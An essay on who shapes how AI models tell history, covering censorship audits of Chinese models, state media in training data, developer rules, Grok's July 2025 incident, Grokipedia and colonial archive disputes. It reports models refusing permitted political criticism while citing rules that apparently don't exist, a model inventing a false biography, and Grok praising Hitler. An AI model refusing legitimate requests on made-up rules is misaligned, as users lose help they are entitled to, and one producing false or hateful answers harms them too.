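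Pan and Xu compared how four Chinese and five American models answered 145 questions about Chinese politics. They wrote the questions using Human Rights Watch reports, events that censors had removed from social media, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. They put the questions to the models, usually in 100 separate conversations, and counted refusals, short answers and answers that did not address the question at all.

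When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, though BaiChuan and ChatGLM did about as well on this measure as OpenAI's models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Users can at least see that something is missing when a model refuses, but this answer gives them no reason to keep looking.

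Pan and Xu tested whether weaker engineering or different customers might explain the gap in refusals. They used 30 of the questions, all on topics that people in China can discuss openly. They chose these by judgment, then checked that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information about them. If Chinese companies had built worse or more cautious models, those models should have refused these questions about as often as the others. The Chinese models refused them much less often, and the gap with American models shrank.

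This doesn't rule out a gap in the training data as an explanation. Censors have spent decades deleting sensitive material from the Chinese web, so a model trained on what remains would do badly on sensitive questions. Pan and Xu therefore also asked the questions in English. The models refused less often in English, but the language mattered much less than whether the model came from a company in China or the United States. Missing Chinese text can't explain the whole difference between the two groups of models.

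Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM refused least and was the only Chinese model they tested in a version from before the Measures took effect, but it also came out of academia, which might explain the difference. Most of the models also date from 2023. If developers now follow the 2025 standard, refusals about history should fall whether or not the answers become more truthful, so researchers will have to check the answers themselves.

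### State media in everyone's training data

A government can also influence models it has no power to regulate. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of this influence. The researchers started with CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, and found that 1.64% of its Chinese-language documents, or 3.1 million, matched news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That is about 41 times the share that matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share matching state news was as high as 24%.

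They then checked whether commercial models had memorized such text. Given the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media, the models completed it correctly 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they completed ordinary phrases from the web.

In the most informative study, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion weights, on state-coordinated news. After as few as 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would have meant no change. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. Because the researchers changed the training data themselves, their experiment is much better evidence of cause than any audit. But articles added at the end of training may affect a model more than the same articles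 scattered among trillions of words, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in commercial models.

Two audits of commercial models found the pattern one would expect from the experiment. In one part of this work, nine people compared pairs of answers without knowing which language each had come from. They rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of pairs. The difference grew with model size, so there is little reason to expect it to disappear in larger models.

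The last study covered 37 countries, each with one dominant language. Models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English where the press was less free, but there was little difference where it was very free. This is a correlation, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge, and language can change a model's answers even without state control. They have since rerun their work on current models and published the results on an interactive website.

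State media are usually free to read and easy to copy, while many independent newspapers now block crawlers. Each newspaper has good reasons to block them, but together they may be increasing the share of government text in models' training data.

### Reluctance to criticise governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) looked for signs that models apply repressive governments' speech rules abroad. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from five companies to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. It sent the requests from Australia, mostly to servers in the United States. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of those about countries that don't.

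Some models cited rules that don't seem to exist. They claimed a general policy against criticising named leaders such as Xi Jinping, but then wrote a flyer criticising Donald Trump or King Charles. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the king of Thailand and cited the country's law against insulting him, although nobody in the exchange was in Thailand.

The Board tested political criticism, and a model that won't write a protest flyer might still describe a massacre accurately. The Board also couldn't identify the cause of the pattern it found, which could be training data, safety training, deliberate restrictions or ordinary caution about endangering protesters. The results still show that users can encounter something resembling another country's censorship even when that country has no authority over them.

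### Telling a public rule from control of memory

Publishing a rule isn't enough to make it legitimate. China published both the Measures and the standard, but someone who reads that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist isn't told that a rule might have shaped the answer. The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a legal restriction or government pressure has shaped an answer, and which country it came from. Vought's memorandum partly addresses this by letting agencies ask vendors about changes they made to comply with foreign regulations, but it doesn't suggest asking about changes they made to please the US government.

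People also need a court that can rule against the government. Perinçek had one, and the groups in Philadelphia may have one too. Luzgin could appeal, but Russia's Supreme Court upheld his fine. Even independent courts can review only the cases people bring to them, so they are of little use against a filter nobody knows about.

Independent archives matter because they hold the evidence that could prove a government wrong. The Gayssot Act bans Holocaust denial but leaves the documents where anyone can check them. Changing a panel in Philadelphia is less serious than destroying the records behind it, because a later government can restore the panel. For the same reason, the president's power to dismiss the head of the National Archives, which Trump used in February 2025, deserves at least as much attention as the signs outside a museum.

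Finally, people must be free to argue against the rule itself. In December 2005, nineteen prominent French historians called for the repeal of France's memory laws, including the Gayssot Act, and nobody prosecuted them. A chatbot in France can explain their objections and quote deniers to refute them. By contrast, when Pan and Xu asked a Chinese model about internet censorship, it answered that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law.

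By these tests, laws against Holocaust denial are defensible where they stay narrow, and China's rules on historical content are not. The American contract terms fall in between. They are public, companies can challenge them in court, and they apply only to what the government buys. But the General Services Administration may also judge models on "other factors determined by the Government", which is far too vague for a rule about truth.

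States have a stronger claim to make companies disclose what they withhold than to decide which account of events models give. A disclosure law would help historians whatever their politics, and it would still be useful after a change of government. Under such a law, someone who asked about the cannery strike and got an answer that left out the beating could find out whether a filter had removed it and who had asked for the filter.

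## The case for developers and users deciding

Developers already have the authority that archives, communities and states are claiming. Some countries limit this authority by law, but for most questions about the past, the company that trains a model decides how it should answer. Users decide what to ask and whether to believe the reply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each published some of the rules they give their models, so outsiders can see part of how they use this power.

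### What the companies have published

The most detailed rules are in the October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*. OpenAI asks its models to answer factual questions from reliable evidence. On topics with several perspectives, they should describe the significant views fairly and give each one space in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. They must not push an agenda, which OpenAI says includes "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints".

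Some of OpenAI's worked examples are about history. When a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square, the model should describe the 1989 protests and massacre and mention that China censors the subject. OpenAI gives two wrong answers, a refusal and a pleasant account of the square as a place for national celebrations. When a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the model should write it while noting that his policies killed millions.

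Objectivity is a default that users, and businesses that build products on the model, can switch off with an explicit instruction. The rule against avoiding sensitive topics is weaker, because context alone can override it. If the cannery's owners built a chatbot about the company's history, they could tell it to describe the 1962 strike from management's side, and visitors might never learn of the instruction. OpenAI does warn that some kinds of deception break its usage policies. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it also promises never to use its own standing instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose.

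OpenAI has since revised the rules, and its *Model Release Notes* list an August 18, 2026, update that clarifies how models should handle false premises. This matters for history because people often ask why something happened when it never did.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 21, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, relying more on judgement than on worked examples. On politics, Anthropic wants Claude to give different viewpoints "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". It also wants Claude to state clear evidence plainly even when some people would rather not hear it, and it lets businesses adjust the default.

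xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. In 2025 this made it unusually open. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their leading models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). But in September 2026 the newest prompts that xAI had posted were from November 18, 2025, so they may no longer match what Grok receives.

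### Why leave the choice to them

Somebody has to set a model's default, because any description of a strike has to mention some things before others. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to follow only the instructions they judged good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It would rather set a few firm limits and leave the rest to users.

Publishing the default also lets people tell a mistake from a policy, which they can't do with a secret filter. If ChatGPT refused to discuss Tiananmen, a user could point to the page where OpenAI calls that refusal a violation.

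Adults are also entitled to a partisan account. A student preparing for a debate may want the cannery management's strongest case, and the picketer's granddaughter may want the union's. Neither would need permission to borrow a one-sided book. If they distrust one company's model, they can try another, which protects against a single official history.

These are good arguments for letting developers set defaults, but they don't amount to a mandate. Nobody chose OpenAI to look after historical memory, and it can rewrite the Model Spec whenever it likes. Archivists aren't elected either, but a donor can hold an archive to the terms of a signed deed. A user who objects to a developer's defaults can only stop using its models, and only a handful of companies make the leading ones.

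Those models also learn from much of the same web. If three of them give the same account of a massacre, they may be drawing on independent sources or on the same Wikipedia article. Most developers keep their training data secret, so it is hard to find out which. Users can ask a model for a different perspective, but that won't recover a document that was filtered out before training.

### Grok in July 2025

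An owner can also change an answer quickly. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Elon Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of Musk's, according to WBUR (2025).

To test how far such changes went, New York Times reporters recreated older versions of Grok by applying the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, and asked them 41 political questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By July 11, 2025, more than half of the answers had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, FlowingData (2025) reports, so Musk could evidently change Grok quickly but couldn't precisely control which way its answers moved.

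In May 2025, Grok engaged in Holocaust denial and repeated false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and published the prompt. Grok later annoyed Musk by answering, correctly, that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. He promised to have Grok "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

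Over the weekend of July 5, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims when there was good evidence for them. Late on July 7, xAI changed some of the code behind the version of Grok that replies to people on X.

On July 8 Grok called itself "MechaHitler". It accused a woman in a screenshot of celebrating the deaths of white children in a flood, and treated a Jewish surname as the explanation. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure would best deal with "this problem", Grok chose Adolf Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts then goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" instruction and stopped Grok's text replies that day, 16 hours after the code change. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission.

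NPR traced the behaviour to the weekend's instructions. When xAI apologised a few days later, it gave a different explanation. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI's engineers experimented on the prompt to find the lines responsible and blamed three old ones that the code change had accidentally restored. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the others told it to match the tone of a post and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. xAI concluded that these lines had made Grok echo whatever extremists wrote to it.

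xAI was in a better position than NPR to know, but outsiders couldn't check its account. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the line about offending people appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts (Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, sets out the discrepancy). Anyone who had carefully read the published instructions had therefore missed one of those that mattered. A published rule can only be criticised usefully if it is the rule in use, and outsiders need some way to confirm that.

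Musk unveiled a new model, Grok 4, the day after the outburst. The model looked up Musk's opinions before answering some questions, according to AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025). Willison reports that xAI responded by telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

None of this shows that Musk wanted Grok to praise Hitler, and xAI could undo the damage as fast as it had caused it. But xAI needed only a few sentences to change what Grok said about the Nazis, while a textbook publisher who wanted to change what children learn about them would need years and the cooperation of many people, any of whom might object. Grok's French post about the gas chambers at Auschwitz came four months after xAI's fix.

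### Grokipedia

On October 27, 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes and revises. Musk presented it as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considers politically biased. Readers can suggest corrections but can't edit the articles.

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared nearly all of Grokipedia's 885,279 articles with Wikipedia's within days of the launch. Triedman is a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise but did this work independently. Grokipedia had only about 12% as many articles as the English Wikipedia, but the matching Wikipedia pages drew roughly 69% of the English Wikipedia's page views. xAI seems to have started with the topics people already read about, so a forgotten cannery strike would probably have been left out.

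About 56% of the articles carried a notice that xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia. To measure the overlap, Triedman and Mantzarlis converted short passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculated how closely the lists matched. Identical passages score 1. Articles with the notice averaged 0.90 and those without it 0.77. Some articles without the notice were also partly copied, such as one on an Indian power station that repeated Wikipedia's error "Commissioned on 1996".

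In a random sample, Grok had done most of its rewriting on Wikipedia's best articles, and especially on biographies, politics, society and history. It also used different sources. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of outlets that they have judged reliable, unreliable or bad enough to blacklist, and by that list Grokipedia did worse:

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
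| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for articles without the Wikipedia notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

Reliability scores that other researchers had compiled from expert ratings gave a similar result, so the finding doesn't depend only on a list drawn up by Wikipedia's editors, whom Musk accuses of bias. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times, while Wikipedia didn't cite it at all. Those 42 are a trivial share of Grokipedia's citations, but it is hard to think of a good reason for an encyclopedia's author to rely on Stormfront even once.

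Grokipedia has changed since then. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025, revised October 2026) compared 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles collected in September 2026. Grokipedia cited proportionally fewer academic and journalistic sources than Wikipedia, and more user-generated content and publications from NGOs and think tanks. Triedman and Mantzarlis had found more academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains. Both findings can be right, because the later study classified each cited work instead of its website, and looked at different articles almost a year later.

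Neither study checked whether the articles are true, and a scholarly source isn't always the best one. For the mourning song from 1931, the clan's own website might be better than the anthropologist's monograph. Mehdizadeh and colleagues also note that xAI hasn't disclosed Grok's training data, so nobody outside the company knows how much Grok learned from Wikipedia before it began competing with the site.

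Grokipedia also provides some of the best evidence for competition. Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe a study by Leung and Strumpf of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies. Those with a counterpart on Grokipedia later attracted more readers and more human edits, and editing rose most where the two versions differed most. More edits don't guarantee better articles, but a rival account seems to have drawn people back to the original. Grokipedia would be a better check on Wikipedia if xAI had taken less of its content from there.

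### Scoring even-handedness

Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness in November 2025, while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) reports. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposite sides. A tester might ask for an essay on why Republican health policy is better, then one on why Democratic health policy is better.

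A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both answers and estimates the probability that they are equally helpful and thorough. A pair passes if the estimate is high enough, and the score is the share of pairs that pass. The test separately measures how often the tested model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. These models are now old. Anthropic had its own model grade the answers, which looks like a conflict of interest, although its models didn't come first. As a check, it had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers in which one sounded helpful and neutral but hadn't done what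 the user asked.

A high score is good evidence that a model doesn't favour one American party over the other when people ask it for help, but much weaker evidence about how it handles history. Two equally thorough essays can contain the same error or leave out the same event. The method also only makes sense if both requests deserve equal treatment, which is a reasonable assumption for tax policy but an absurd one for whether the Holocaust happened. Many disputes about the past have more than two sides, or sides that don't correspond to American parties. Each score also applies only to one model under one set of instructions. Grok praised Hitler on X four months before Grok 4 came second in this test.

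*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of scenarios OpenAI uses to test whether its models follow the Model Spec. The company reports that its newer models comply better. These tests help show whether OpenAI does what it said it would, but they don't measure whether its rules are good.

### Asking the public

Developers can answer the complaint that they lack a mandate by letting other people help write the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. Participants in the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, voted on each other's proposals and could add their own. The researchers turned the most widely supported proposals into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. They then trained one small model on each constitution.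 The two models did equally well on language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test.

The researchers kept proposals that different groups of voters supported and left out those that divided them. That is a sensible way to find common ground, but it would drop most proposals about contested history, because groups disagree about that history.

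Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The 2026 constitution credits Anthropic's staff, outside reviewers and several Claude models, but not a public vote.

OpenAI has continued to consult people, first in pilot studies with about 1,000 participants, which it conceded did not yet reflect broad perspectives. It then surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec and that the company made changes where they didn't. Some of these changes appeared in the version of September 12, 2025. The public's role is still advisory, because OpenAI's staff approve every revision.

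Surveys like these are a reasonable way to choose a default tone or decide when a model should volunteer an opinion, but they give little say to the communities that records come from. A representative sample of 1,000 Americans would include perhaps twenty Native Americans, from almost as many tribes, and very probably nobody from the clan whose song is on the disc.

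## Whether holding a record gives authority over its copies

The five groups that claim authority over the record disagree mainly about these questions:

- Does whoever holds a record decide what other people may do with copies of it?
- Can people who let a company train a model on their records later withdraw permission?
- Can a model give a neutral account of a past that people still dispute?
- When should someone withhold a record that is true?
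- What do people lose when they read an AI system's answer in place of the record?

The first question is much older than AI. Governments, museums and families have argued for decades over photographs and objects taken from people who could not refuse, and over displaced archives, which are records removed from the place where they were created, usually during a war or at the end of colonial rule.

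### The files Britain took home

In May 1961 the Colonial Office told its administrators which papers to withhold from the governments that would soon replace them. According to History Workshop, these included papers that might embarrass Britain, compromise intelligence sources, or be "used unethically by Ministers in the successor Governments". Officials destroyed many files and sent thousands of others to Britain, where they became known as the "migrated archives".

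Kenya asked Britain for its files in 1967, and Britain refused. The public learned of Britain's collection of colonial files only in 2011, when elderly Kenyans were suing Britain over torture in detention camps during the Mau Mau rebellion of the 1950s. In 2012, Bowcott and Norton-Taylor reported in The Guardian that the Foreign Office had promised to release 8,800 files from 37 former colonies. Tony Badger, the historian who oversaw the release, said the files should have been public in the 1980s. Banton, a former archivist at Britain's National Archives, later put the total number of files at just under 20,000.

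Britain treated the files as its own because its officials had written them. Kenya claimed them because it had succeeded the colonial government. The former detainees needed to read the files, whoever owned them, because they were evidence of what British officials had done to the detainees. In 2013 Britain agreed to pay £19.9 million to 5,228 Kenyans.

The originals are still in Britain, held at Kew in west London, according to the National Archives' *Records of Former Colonial Administrations*. Anyone can read the open files there, but that is of limited use to someone in Nairobi. In December 2024 Britain gave Kenya's president, William Ruto, more than 307,000 digital images, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Kenya* (2026). She called the process ongoing but did not say whether ordinary Kenyans can see the images.

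Kenya had little law to rely on. A 1983 UN treaty would give newly independent states the archives they need to run their territory, but too few countries have ratified it for it to take effect.

### Two archives from Baghdad

After the American invasion in 2003, the Iraqi exile Kanan Makiya obtained the records of Saddam Hussein's Ba'ath Party. His organisation, the Iraq Memory Foundation, kept them at his family's house in Baghdad, then moved them to the United States as the violence grew. In 2008 the Hoover Institution, a research centre and library at Stanford University, took in more than 4,000 boxes and nearly six million digital files.

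*The Hoover Institution's Documents Return to Iraq* (Ameadi, 2020) describes how Saad Eskander, who ran Iraq's national library, had opposed the removal from the start. American and Canadian archivists' associations also called for the documents' return, while Makiya maintained that Iraq's government had agreed to Hoover's role, according to Shafaq News' *Former Iraqi Baath party's archive in Baghdad again*. The foundation accepted that the files belonged to the Iraqi people, and nobody seriously argued that Hoover owned them. The dispute was about who should look after them until Iraq was safe enough.

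*The Archives of Saddam Hussein's Baʿth Party and the Politics of Remembering* (Brill) reports that a US military plane flew the papers to Iraq on August 31, 2020. The Hoover Institution kept a complete digital copy, which people can read at Stanford and in Washington under Hoover's own access rules. Hoover counts more than 200 researchers who have used the collection and more than 500 publications that draw on it. It has since given a copy to Iraq's ambassador.

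A doctoral student in California could read about an informer in Basra, but Iraqis, including the informer's victims, did not immediately gain the same access. The Algemeiner's *Return to Iraq of Ba’ath Archives Raises Fears for Jewish Archives* (2020) reports that the location of the originals was still secret six weeks after the flight, because of fears that people would use the files to take revenge.

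The secrecy may still have been wise, because a list of informers and suspects can be used by future torturers as well as to convict past ones. Montgomery and Brill, in *The Captured Baʿthist State Records from the 2003 Iraq War*, describe two earlier returns. In 2005 the University of Colorado sent back secret police files for the trials of Saddam and his associates over the Anfal, their campaign of mass killing against the Kurds. In 2013 the US military covertly returned a vast collection to Iraq's security services, which Montgomery and Brill describe as sectarian.

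Ownership of the second archive is disputed. In May 2003 American soldiers found thousands of Jewish books and documents in the flooded basement of Saddam's secret police headquarters. The US National Archives took them to Washington for restoration under an agreement with the occupation authority. PBS reports that the documents were due back in Iraq once the work was finished, by June 2014. The United States extended the stay to 2018 and then to 2021. Iraq was still negotiating for the archive's return in October 2025, according to Shafaq News' *Iraq, US talks to repatriate Jewish Archives* (2025).

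Iraq relies on that agreement, and the State Department has broadly accepted its position. In The Forward's *Iraqi Jewish Trove Will Go Back To Baghdad Despite Protests* (2017), a spokesman said that keeping the archive abroad would need a new agreement with Iraq. JIMENA, a group that represents Jews from the Middle East and North Africa, replied in The Jerusalem Post that the archive is the patrimony of Iraqi Jews and that nobody consulted them in 2003. It seems perverse to give a community's books to the state whose police seized them. But Iraqi Jews don't all agree with JIMENA, and one writer whose family came from Baghdad argued in The Forward's *Send Iraqi Jewish Archive Back Where It Belongs* that taking things, promising to return them and then keeping them is stealing.

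Iraq also has a Jewish community, though it has shrunk from more than 130,000 people in the 1940s to a few dozen. In October 2026 the community opened a museum in a former Jewish school in Baghdad, as Naharnet's *Baghdad's first Jewish museum opens its doors* (2026) reports. Members of the community could reasonably want the archive there.

The National Archives has put scans of the collection online for everyone. This has helped researchers and families but hasn't ended the dispute, presumably because the two sides also want to be recognized as the archive's rightful heirs.

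### Harvard's photographs of enslaved people

In 1850 the Harvard scientist Louis Agassiz had seven enslaved people in South Carolina photographed to support his theory that the races had separate origins. The photographer, J. T. Zealy, took daguerreotypes, early photographs on metal plates. One man, Renty, had to undress, and his daughter Delia was stripped to the waist. A researcher found the plates in the attic of a Harvard museum in 1976, and the university claimed them as its property.

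Tamara Lanier, who traces her descent to Renty, wrote to Harvard in 2011 to ask how it used the pictures. Harvard promised to keep her informed but didn't. In 2017 it put Renty's face on a book cover and a conference programme without telling her. She sued in 2019 for the plates and damages.

Lanier lost her claim to own the plates. The first judge held that the subject of a photograph has no property interest in it, "regardless of how objectionable the photograph's origins may be", as WBUR (2021) reported. Massachusetts' highest court agreed in 2022. It also found that she had sued too late to claim the plates, according to CommonWealth Beacon. One judge proposed a new right for descendants of enslaved people to recover objects made through their ancestors' enslavement, but others objected that judges shouldn't create a right without precedent.

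The court did let Lanier sue for emotional distress. In *Tamara Lanier v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (FindLaw), it reasoned that because Harvard had taken part in the "horrific actions" that produced the pictures, the university owed her a careful response once she had identified herself as a descendant, sent documents and asked for information. That duty gave her no veto over the pictures, and the court accepted that Harvard had free speech rights to use them in a book and at a conference.

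Harvard gave up the plates less than four years after Mass Law Blog concluded that it would keep them "in perpetuity" unless it changed its mind. Harvard and Lanier settled in May 2025, although Harvard still hadn't confirmed that she was related to Renty (WBUR, 2025). In March 2026 the International African American Museum in Charleston announced that it had the plates and would exhibit photographs made from them, according to WBUR's *Early photos of enslaved people in 1850 head home from Harvard* (2026). Lanier had wanted the plates to go there, so she got most of what the courts had refused her.

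Copyright no longer protects photographs from 1850, so Harvard's power over copies came mostly from holding the plates. It could decide who photographed them and on what terms. Lanier's lawyer said Harvard made money from licensing the images, and Harvard threatened to sue the artist Carrie Mae Weems for using them in her work, according to an opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). That power has weakened now that Renty's picture is in books and all over the web, and neither Harvard nor the museum in Charleston can recall those copies.

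### The American consent rule

The Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act (NAGPRA) of 1990 requires US museums and other institutions that receive federal money to return Native American human remains, sacred objects and certain other items to tribes and descendants. Under rules that took effect in January 2024, an institution must obtain "free, prior, and informed consent" before allowing anyone to exhibit, access or research such an item while it still holds it.

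If a museum asks a tribe for consent and gets no reply, it must keep the item closed, according to the National NAGPRA Program's *Guidance on the Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act (NAGPRA)* (2024). Chicago's Field Museum covered several displays that January, First American Art Magazine reports. A museum that holds an item protected under the Act can no longer decide alone who sees it.

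The rule covers only the original item, not copies or records of it. NATHPO, the association of tribal historic preservation officers, asked the government to treat casts, replicas and digital data made from human remains as human remains. Twelve other comments made similar requests, and some wanted a ban on selling such data without the tribe's consent. In its reply in the Federal Register (2023), the Department of the Interior rejected all these requests as "inconsistent with the Act". It also refused to cover photographs and documents. Tribes can ask to see such records, but they have no right under the Act to take them back or restrict access to them.

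The Code of Federal Regulations' *Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Regulations* (2023) define research as any means of "acquiring or preserving information" about an item, which seems to cover a new 3-D scan of a sacred mask. But if a museum scanned the mask in 2015, nothing in the Act they implement clearly stops it from giving the file to an AI company, even after it has returned the mask.

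The clan's mourning song has the same problem. Under NAGPRA, nobody can sell an object that belongs to a whole group, so if the singer had sold the anthropologist a clan mask in 1931, the sale might well have been invalid. But he sold a performance, and the disc is probably, legally, a record of the clan's culture and not one of its cultural items, so the consent rule wouldn't apply.

Some of the people who do this work want museums to go further than the law. Domeischel, Lofaro and Hebert (2025), in *Considering NAGPRA When Crafting a Digitization Policy or Protocol*, knew of no law or regulation that restricts the scanning of records linked to repatriated items. They propose four levels of sensitivity, which museums should work out with tribes before they scan anything:

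| Level | Examples | What the museum does |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Private details of a ceremony | Doesn't scan them |
| Highly sensitive | Photographs of burials, skeletal data | Shares them only with the affected communities' informed consent |
| Possibly sensitive | Records that tribes haven't yet reviewed | Reviews each request and consults |
| Not sensitive at present | Field notes that tribes have reviewed, without site locations | Can make them available |

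The first level matters most for AI because a company can't train a model on a file that doesn't exist. But if the only paper copy burns, the tribe loses the record too.

### Who decides whether to scan

Digital copies seem to offer a way to settle these disputes, since the holder can keep the original while everyone else gets to see it. In 2018 the Senegalese economist Felwine Sarr and the French art historian Bénédicte Savoy reported to President Macron that French public collections held about 90,000 objects from sub-Saharan Africa, and recommended returning those taken without consent. They also urged France to digitise the material and give everyone free access to the images.

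The legal scholars Mathilde Pavis and Andrea Wallace objected to the second proposal in 2019, in a response that more than a hundred scholars and practitioners signed. They argued that if the objects belong to African communities, those communities should decide whether to digitise them and who may use the images. If France published everything first, they argued, it would again be deciding without the owners. They also noted that France was proposing more openness for African heritage than it required of its own national collections.

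Pavis and Wallace have the better argument about images, especially of sacred things. If France publishes a high-resolution scan of a mask before returning it, the community can no longer keep the mask's appearance private. But people in Dakar can't ask for an object if they don't know that a museum in Paris has it. Museums should therefore publish lists of what they hold without waiting for permission, but ask the communities the objects came from before publishing pictures.

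The Library of Congress has shown that digital return can work. In 1890 the anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes recorded members of the Passamaquoddy tribe in Maine on wax cylinders, among the first field recordings ever made. The cylinders later went to the Library, which restored the sound in the 2010s and gave the tribe copies. Passamaquoddy listeners identified songs and stories, improved the catalogue entries and helped decide which recordings the Library could put online. They also attached Labels, one of which marks the material as not for sale. Dwayne Tomah, a Passamaquoddy language keeper, has learned songs from the cylinders and sings them in public.

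The Library still has the cylinders, but it shares decisions about copies. Hoover returned the original papers to Iraq but continued to set the rules for its own copy. A tribe or country that wants control over how people use its records may get more from the Library's arrangement than from Hoover's, even though the Library kept the originals.

One dispute of this kind already involves an AI company, KoBold Metals, an American firm backed by Bill Gates that uses AI to look for minerals. The AfricaMuseum, outside Brussels, holds geological records from the Belgian Congo. In July 2025, KoBold signed an agreement with the Congolese government to explore the country. The two also proposed digitising the museum's records and making them public, though ZAM Magazine points out that KoBold has a clear interest in analysing them first.

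KoBold presents itself as helping with a Congolese request, according to Mining Weekly's *Belgian museum, US mining company at odds over colonial-era Congo archive*. The museum's director, Bart Ouvry, told DW that he would work with the company on certain files but would not let it take over the whole archive. The Belgian government also refuses to give a foreign company exclusive access. Belgium's 2022 law on returning colonial collections excludes archives, so Congo can't use it. The museum is instead digitising the records with Congo's geological service. This could take up to five years, and both countries will have the data.

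Belgium is right to refuse one company exclusive access to public records. It would have a weaker case for also deciding which partners Congo may choose to study Congo's rocks. If Congo received its copy first and could license it non-exclusively, the museum would keep its archive, and KoBold, which wants Congo's minerals, could negotiate with Congo's government.

### From copies to trained models

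People in these disputes based their claims on holding the record, making it, appearing in it, or governing the place it came from. None of these grounds automatically gave anyone authority over every copy, and each becomes weaker once a company has trained a model on the copies.

Holding a record mostly gives power over the first copy. Harvard could refuse a photographer, and an archive can refuse an AI company, but neither can do much about copies already in circulation. An AI company with a scraped archive on its servers also holds the records, but that gives it no better claim to decide what happens to them than Britain had in 1963.

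NAGPRA's rules distinguish *possession or control*, which means having enough legal interest in an item to direct its use, from *custody*, which means having a duty to care for it without that interest. An AI company could be a custodian of its training data and of the documents its system retrieves. It could list the files, follow the rightful owner's instructions and delete what it has no right to keep. Custody fits the model's weights badly, because they contain no list of files and no separate records that the company could return.

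Authorship is the claim with the strongest legal support, but it is often the least just. Colonial officials wrote the migrated archives, Ba'ath officials wrote the party's files, and Agassiz commissioned the photographs. In each case, the author's side had done the harm that made the records important. Copyright, the main law people have used against AI companies over training data, also starts from authorship. It can help a living novelist, but to use the mourning song, the company would probably need permission from the anthropologist's heirs, who could give it without asking the clan.

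The people in a record have a stronger moral claim, but they don't all want the same thing. The Kenyan detainees needed the files opened, while an informer named in the Ba'ath records would want those records closed. A rule that let any subject close a record could have helped the British officials implicated in the Kenyan files. Subjects can more reasonably expect what Lanier asked for in 2011, which was to know how the holder used the pictures and to get a proper answer.

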